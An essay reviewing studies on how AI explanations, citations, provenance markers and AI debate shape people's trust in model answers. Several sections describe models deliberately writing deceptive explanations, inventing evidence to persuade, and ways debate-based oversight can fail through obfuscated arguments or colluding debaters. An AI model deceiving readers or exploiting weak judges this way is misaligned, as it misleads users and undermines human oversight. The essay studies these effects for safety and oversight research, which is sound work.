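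### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions from one of three models, which got between 50% and 63% of the questions right. When people read the models' usual explanations, they rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one only about 59–60% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75–78% of the time.

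The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. The extra text made every answer more acceptable, as rewrite A did in the example of the 200 solutions.

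Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably, which would be useful if they reflected the model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's confidence better predicted which answers were right. People's own answers were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

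### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

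The paper gives the hit rate H and the precision P, which is the share of accepted answers that were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate is H × (1 − P) ÷ P:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d-prime | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
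| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast between types of explanation than their figures support. They conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided version really helps people tell right from wrong. But people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. They accepted more answers, both right and wrong, though most of the increase was in right ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of a few points in false acceptance could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in d-prime. The two-sided version still looks safest where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

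### Explanations written to deceive

In Palod and colleagues' study, the wrong answers were a model's honest mistakes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had GPT-3 argue for false verdicts on purpose. In an online experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some people saw only the verdict and others also saw an explanation. The researchers' regression implies these average ratings:

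| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict misled people more than the deceptive explanation did, but people who saw only the verdict still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones. Adding the explanation moved both ratings by another quarter of a point, enough to put false headlines above true ones. Among the 610 people who rated trivia statements, explanations made no significant difference. The wrong verdict alone led people to rate false statements a point higher than true ones, perhaps because they had little idea of the answers.

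Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. For headlines, the average change was about 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one, according to their table (their text assigns the figures differently). Most people already leaned the right way, so honest explanations had less room to move them, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing. Simpler writing is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length or reading level.

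Readers did notice some bad arguments, believing false headlines less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. They can spot that kind of gap by reading the explanation, but an invented fact looks the same as a real one. If anything, deceptive explanations more easily misled people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline.

Deceptive arguments aren't always more persuasive than factual ones. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, CHI 2026) tested eight deceptive strategies on 602 people. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy claims, such as a ban on selling petrol cars, before and after reading an argument by Claude Sonnet 4. Only two strategies changed opinions significantly more than a factual argument did, and only when the argument opposed the reader's existing view. One was to invent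 or cherry-pick evidence, and the other was to exploit uncertainty by demanding that opponents prove the claim wrong.

When the invented evidence opposed people's views, it moved them in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. In follow-up interviews with ten people, one participant thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the overall argument possible. So a reader can notice a false detail and still accept the conclusion it was meant to support. Because policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, the study can't show whether readers became worse at recognising the truth.

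### Harder to read and more persuasive

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that plainer messages were less persuasive, which suggests that easy reading is not the main source of persuasion. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, without knowing which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them.

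People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy was 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy was 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so people followed wrong advice about 38% of the time when it came from a human and 45% when it came from Claude. D-prime, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, works out at about 1.09 with humans and 1.06 with Claude. Claude therefore got people to accept more advice of both kinds without making them better at judging it. Half of the advice was wrong, and people who talked to Claude scored about 69% overall, slightly less than those who had no help.

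Claude's messages were harder to read on every readability measure the researchers used. One was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Claude's messages averaged a grade of 8.2 and the humans' 3.5. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14.

This counts against the idea that people believe whatever is easiest to read. Processing fluency may still play a role, because the formula measures only word and sentence length. A message like "its B trust me" gets a very low grade level but gives the reader almost nothing to process. Eighth-grade prose is also easy for most adults, and a coherent paragraph may feel clearer than a fragment.

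Liu and colleagues also tested whether expressed conviction helped explain why people followed Claude's advice more often than humans' advice. They counted absolute words such as "completely" and "totally", then multiplied Claude's extra use of these words by the link between the words and persuasion. By this estimate, conviction accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage. It was the only one of five features with a significant effect when the researchers tested them together. Claude also hedged less than humans, but hedging did not predict persuasion.

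Conviction thus explains less than a fifth of the advantage, and that link is only a correlation. A persuader with a strong argument may also use stronger words. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a second study, DeepSeek V3 used absolute words more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans in the first study, although it did beat them when arguing for wrong answers.

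### When rewriting turns "may" into "is"

A model can also express more certainty than the original writer did. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve a text's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but a model's simpler paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

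The researchers had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model then compared the certainty of each original and its rewrite. People often disagree about such comparisons, but in a test with 129 people, this model's judgments were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were.

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed it in 44–75%. Most models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing could increase the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

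Journalists also changed the certainty of the same findings in 23.9% of their published versions, although they may have had more information than the single sentence. Larger models still changed certainty often, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% of its news rewrites and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced the average for news from 64% to 42%. It also nearly eliminated the overall bias, because the remaining errors were split about equally between increases and decreases in certainty.

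Belem and colleagues did not measure what readers believed, but in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, changing "not sure" to "sure" was enough to raise people's confidence substantially. Some training methods use a second model to make rough reasoning readable. If that model removes a justified "may", the text becomes easier to accept and readers lose a warning. The experiments on legibility training would probably not have revealed this problem, because they used grade-school mathematics, which contains few such words.

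### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Accepting an AI system's wrong answers is called over-reliance, and explanations can sometimes reduce it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking it. An explanation should therefore help if the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easier. If checking takes as much effort as before, people should rely on the AI just as much.

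In a simple version of this idea, a reader checks an answer when

p × q × L > k

where p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose that a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, p is 20% and q is 80%. A check is then worth 4.8 minutes. A reader won't spend ten minutes on it, but will if an explanation cuts the time to three. A fluent explanation may also lower p. If the reader now thinks that the answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, a check seems worth just 1.2 minutes, and even the three-minute check no longer happens. The same explanation can do both, so whether it reduces over-reliance depends on which effect is larger.

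Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, provide the clearest contrary evidence. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from law-school admission tests, along with AI answers, six right and four wrong. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with the right ones 62.5% of the time and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. With explanations written by ChatGPT-5, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

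Like rewrite B, these explanations helped readers accept more correct solutions and fewer incorrect ones. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers could check each step of the explanation against the text. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and each group had only 20 people.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In a study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further (48.8%) but made people more confident. In a larger study, when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Matching a verbal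 description to a pattern of shapes may take as much effort as solving the puzzle, so the explanation saves little. But the written explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also account for some of the contrast.

People may not check an answer they already agree with, even when checking takes little effort. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion trusted it more and found fewer of the errors. This is a correlation, and missing an error could also have led people to agree. But the result fits the cost-benefit account, because someone who is already convinced sees little to gain from checking.

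### Do readers grow wary of AI?

In Liu and colleagues' first study, Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, while human persuaders lost no influence over the ten questions. The advantage shrank significantly only when Claude argued for wrong answers, so quiz takers seem to have become more discriminating rather than just more suspicious.

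One reason may be that people caught Claude arguing for something they knew was wrong. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They may also have tired of its style. Another model counted more repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices in Claude's writing than in the humans'. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Real users might learn more slowly, because few systems are wrong half the time.

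Suspicion of AI style is a poor defence if readers can't recognise AI text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to evaluate research abstracts. Some were written by people, some were human-written but edited by a small Llama model, and some were generated entirely by that model. Participants felt confident in their guesses but could not reliably tell which was which. They rated the edited abstracts as the most trustworthy and the fully generated ones as the least. They also tended to prefer abstracts they believed people had written. Readers with this preference will sometimes mark down human writing that they mistake for AI text, and trust AI text that they mistake for human writing.

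## Citations and source markers: showing readers what can be checked

Readers who can't judge an AI answer from its prose may be able to check it against an outside source. A citation makes this possible if the cited page supports the claim and somebody reads it. But like a precise figure or a confident tone, a citation can also lead readers to believe a claim without opening the source.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) reported an early audit of search engines that write an answer and cite web pages for it. They put 1,450 questions to each of four engines. People rated each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and usefulness, then read the cited pages to check whether they supported it. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support their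 sentence. An engine that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

| Engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, or 65% without YouChat. The engines with more precise citations seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.96) and, based on the averages in the table, less fluent (about −0.84). With only four engines, the fluency result could easily be chance, and the usefulness result only just passes the usual test of significance.

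Copying probably explains the correlation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the answer did not address the question. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that polished writing hides bad citations.

### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

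Later audits still found many citations that didn't support their claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put citation accuracy at 40–80%, depending on the system. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report. For the 11 leading models in the test, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

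When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the drop. These percentages may be too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. An AI judge scored the claims, and the companies have since released newer models.

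Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did better. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected them for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and for the other 7.0% the researchers' software found nothing relevant in the text it could retrieve. Claims linked to more credible sites were not much more likely to be supported, so choosing better sources would not solve the problem.

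*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. For all but one model, nearly all the cited papers existed. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper (10.6% according to a second AI judge). The success rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts, or 84% if partial support counts too. Because the audits use different scoring rules and questions, they can't show how much citations have improved since 2023.

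### A real source, a supporting source and an opened source

A citation may not support the claim it is attached to, and even when it does, people may not read it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, collected nine answers from Google for an experiment. One answer recommended a booster vaccine every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited, though real and on topic, gave a much wider age range.

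The other answer was about how governments fight inflation. It suggested higher spending and lower taxes, which raise inflation, and cited an article on seven ways to fight deflation. The article may well have supported those measures, but for a different problem. Anyone who opened the link would have seen the mistake from the title.

Few people open links, though. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references more than users of the other chatbots, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4. If 16 of every 100 citations led to the wrong paper and readers opened 12 of the 100 at random, they would find about two of the 16. They could do better by opening the citations for the most doubtful claims, but when an answer is fluent, they may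 struggle to tell which those are.

Even a reader who opens every link learns only whether the sources support the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang distinguish this verifiability from factuality. A cited page that repeats a popular myth can fully support a false claim.

### Do unread citations raise belief?

Li and Aral showed search answers to 4,927 Americans, who rated their trust in them from 1 to 7. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, trust was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

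Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. That is broadly right, but they tested only one bad link in an answer whose other links worked. The text was the same in both versions, so the experiment didn't measure whether bad links make people believe false claims. The results are also uncertain enough that one bad link could cancel about half of the small gain in trust from references.

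Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones.

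The citations appeared as numbers, and people saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, so an unchecked random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Participants checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations, but 42% of participants checked at least one, and a bad source may have made them suspicious of later answers. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The trust gained from a random citation seems to disappear once someone checks it, though people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check.

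People who vote on competing AI answers don't consistently reward accurate citations. On *Search Arena* (2025), a site where users compare AI systems that search the web, supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same positive link with users' preferences (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on such votes would do little to teach it to cite the right page. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly placed citations, perhaps because they knew the subject better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations. They also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a fault that readers can spot without opening a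 source.

Citations can also make readers more careful. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants accepted wrong answers less often when sources were listed, even though they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen sources they knew to be accurate, so anyone who clicked got good information. A system that picks its own sources may cite inaccurate ones.

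### A display that counts verified claims

Few readers check sources, so a program could check them first and display the result. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, propose a sidebar that shows what they call provenance density. Next to a text about quantum computing, for example, the sidebar shows a rating of "high", five of five claims verified, and the names of three sources.

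To calculate the score, a program splits the text into claims, searches the web for each one and keeps the top three results. Each source gets a weight:

w = reputation × match³

Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia and government pages, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords that appear in the search result. The score for the whole text is

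D = (1 − P) × tanh[⅕ × Σ (total weight of a claim's sources)^1.2]

where Σ adds up the claims and tanh keeps the result below 1. To find P, the program has the model answer the same question five times and takes the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

A text with five claims scores 0.98 if each claim has two reputable sources that contain all the keywords and the model's answers never contradict each other. If the sources contain only half of the keywords, the score falls to 0.19, because cubing the match greatly reduces the credit for weak matches.

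The formula has two weaknesses. Matching keywords doesn't show that a page agrees with a claim, since a page that refutes it will usually mention the same names. And although the score is called a density, it adds up the support without dividing by the number of claims, so adding five invented claims with no sources wouldn't lower it. Longer texts also tend to score higher. Zhang and colleagues found average scores of 0.79 for established knowledge and 0.64 for recent events. They took this as a sign that the score reflects how settled a topic is, but the answers on established knowledge were also nearly twice as long.

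In a test on 200 AI answers, 41 of which an AI judge marked as false, the score ranked a correct answer above a false one only 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Used alone, the check for contradictions did so 60.1% of the time.

To test the display separately from the formula, the researchers set the markers by hand so that they were always right. Each of 81 participants read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. The false texts contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" but matched the true ones in length and tone. The average ratings were:

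| Shown with the text | False text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| A label saying that AI wrote it | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance markers | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without markers, people did not reliably tell true text from false (p = .43). With markers, they rated true text much higher and false text much lower. This shows that readers notice and use correct markers, but the markers more or less showed them which text was true.

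A wrong marker would probably mislead readers just as easily. Suppose a marker reads "high" for 85% of true texts and 80% of false ones, making it about as informative as the live score. If ratings depend only on the marker, true texts average 7.5 and false ones 7.3. The difference almost disappears, and readers believe false texts about a point more than they did with no marker.

### Is there a "fluency trap"?

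Zhang and colleagues call readers' tendency to trust well-written falsehoods, but distrust accurate text once they learn that AI wrote it, the "fluency trap". Some participants' comments fit the first part. One said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged them by how they flowed.

But all the texts in the experiment were equally polished, so it can't show whether participants would have believed clumsy versions less. The researchers also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. Someone who doesn't know which dynasties ruled ancient China can't recognise an invented one, however well or badly the text is written.

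The comparison without markers also mixed up truth with topic, because the true text was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe, that alone could hide some ability to tell true from false. Only about a third of participants rated the true text without markers, and going by the reported effect size, the real difference could be anywhere from about 1.6 points in favour of the false texts to 0.6 in favour of the true one.

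The study shows that lay readers can have great trouble recognising well-written falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects. To test whether fluency is the cause, researchers would need to compare true and false texts on the same topics, each in a polished and a clumsy version.

### Links to the exact passage

A link to a whole document leaves readers to find the relevant sentence themselves. *Traceable Text* (2024) presents a design that links individual phrases in an AI summary to the corresponding source passages. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, these links should encourage them to check. A reader who thinks a check is worth about a minute won't spend three minutes searching a long report, but may well spend 20 seconds reading a highlighted passage.

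*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately people checked AI answers with known errors, using the full document, passages found by a keyword search, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and reached comparable quality. The AI explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. Unlike an explanation, which is another AI claim to trust, a passage lets readers check the answer against the source's own words.

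*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested links from claims about data to a window showing the steps and results of the analysis. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when given these links than when given no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when given the links than when given no explanation or the program code. Together, these results resemble those for rewrite B, which helped readers accept more correct solutions and fewer incorrect ones. But they come from separate experiments and are based on accuracy ratings, so they don't show how many errors people would catch in practice.

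A quotation can also mislead if it leaves out the surrounding text. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the trained model sometimes defended a wrong answer with real fragments of the story. A program can confirm that such quotations are genuine, as in some experiments on AI debate. But readers may need to see several paragraphs around a quotation to tell that it doesn't support the answer.

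## Two models arguing opposite sides: when persuasion helps the judge

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The idea is that a judge who sees only a quotation can't tell what the writer left out, but an opponent who has read the whole text can point it out. Debate is the strongest counterexample to the worry that rewarding persuasion produces falsely convincing text. Both models try only to convince the judge, yet in some experiments judges become more accurate as the models become more persuasive.

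### Judges who couldn't read the story

The best-known result comes from models that are long out of date. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote about 100 words at the same time, then saw each other's argument. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

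To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This selection never used the correct answer. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as each debater. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

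| Help available | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, so debate helped human judges nearly as much as reading the text would have. The researchers had picked these 21 judges from 30 people because they agreed with each other and explained their answers clearly, so ordinary readers might do worse.

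The researchers then compared more and less persuasive versions of the models. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

### Why competition can make persuasion informative

In the example of the 200 solutions, rewrite A misled readers who compared two solutions when only the incorrect one had been rewritten. If the correct solution gets the same rewrite, the two gains in persuasiveness cancel out. This can't happen with a single adviser, because there is no opposing argument, or with OpenAI's sneaky prover, because the verifier sees each solution on its own.

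But cancelling out only prevents harm. Judges become more accurate only if better debating helps the correct side more. This could happen because a debater wins by exposing an opponent's error, however fluently it is stated. A debater who invents a scene can easily be refuted with a quotation, and inventing one is riskier against a better opponent. The argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

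Khan and colleagues measured the advantage of being right with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength:

P(correct side wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_wrong − R_correct) ÷ 400))

Here R is a debater's rating when arguing for the wrong or the correct answer. If the same model argues both sides, general skill cancels out and the difference in ratings is the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. The model judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 200 points. The advantage was larger for more persuasive models.

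With single advisers, selecting the most persuasive arguments helped the incorrect side more. Khan and colleagues suggest that human-feedback training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones. The same should have been true of the debaters, so the presence of an opponent probably explains why debate had a different result.

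Debate can fail if one side is much better at it. If being right gives a debater a 200-point advantage, a dishonest opponent who is 200 points more persuasive cancels it, and the judge does no better than chance. The two sides must also really compete, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges, since two models that cooperated could agree to hide an error.

The honest side must also be able to show the flaw briefly. One multiplication refutes the claim that 8,051 is prime. But if a long argument contains one subtle mistake, an opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer form of debate in which, under some assumptions, an honest debater can beat such arguments without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one.

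Finally, the judge needs evidence that neither debater can fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) similarly warns that when the judge can't see the image being debated, an eloquent model could describe things that aren't there. The reward model in the disputed human-feedback experiment had no such evidence.

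### The opponent or the quotations?

Either the opponent or the verified quotations could explain why debate helped. Two earlier experiments suggest that the arguments themselves add little. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for a right or wrong answer and picked short extracts to support it. Online workers then had 90 seconds to answer each question with the story in front of them. Extracts from both sides made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

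A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a rebuttal of each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time. The difference was not significant. These null results don't really contradict the later success of debate, because both groups could look at the story and had extracts chosen by opposing writers. The comparison tested only whether adding persuasive prose helped.

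Khan and colleagues separated the effects of arguments and quotations more directly, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In both debates and consultations with a single adviser, the judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, more accurate when it saw arguments with quotations, and most accurate when it saw only quotations. The arguments therefore seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. They didn't repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

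Who chooses the quotations also matters. Michael and colleagues had people, most of them from New York University's debate team, hold debates on similar stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, even though the advisers quoted more of the story (5.8%, against 3.5% in debates). In about half of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced the single adviser partway through the study. The difference in accuracy was also only just significant (p = 0.04).

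When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about as accurate with debate (78%) as with a single adviser (80%). GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). But dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, so an opponent may be most useful when the models are good at misleading people.

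These studies suggest that an opponent helps mainly by bringing out evidence that the other side has reason to leave out. A neutral search program might find some of the same passages, but none of these experiments compared the two.

Verified facts can also mislead a judge who checks only a few claims. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which small models judged debates about invented countries and could ask another model whether the background text supported a claim. The larger judge chose the dishonest side in 1.9% of debates when it could ask no questions and in 9.4% when it could ask two. The rate fell to zero with 20 questions, though over only 39 debates. Sometimes the answering model wrongly contradicted a true claim. In other cases the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant and then trusted the debater who had said it, much as readers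 may trust an answer because it comes with a working link.

The low error rate without any checks is surprising, since the judge had no way to tell a real event from an invented one. But in the published example, the dishonest debater accepted the main facts and argued only that they were misleading. A debater that invented facts might have won much more often.

### When the judge can see everything

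In the reading experiments, debaters knew something that the judge didn't. A person supervising a very capable model may instead have all the information but lack the skill to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic then said whether it agreed and why. Unlike in the earlier debates, neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

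Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judges' false acceptance rate was 7.3–10.0 percentage points lower than when they heard only from the proposer, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. This suggests they got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since general suspicion would have made them reject more correct answers too. In the programming tests, a second adviser defending its own answer didn't reduce false acceptances as much as the critic did, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text.

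In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, one judge had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Instead, it relied on the critique and summarised it. With only five pairings, it is hard to know whether the weak critic or the lack of checking mattered more. In the successful pairings, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added very little.

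Evidence on whether debate helps human judges is still limited for cases where no text is hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

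This supports the idea that the opponent matters even without a quotation checker. But the debate group started lower, and guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

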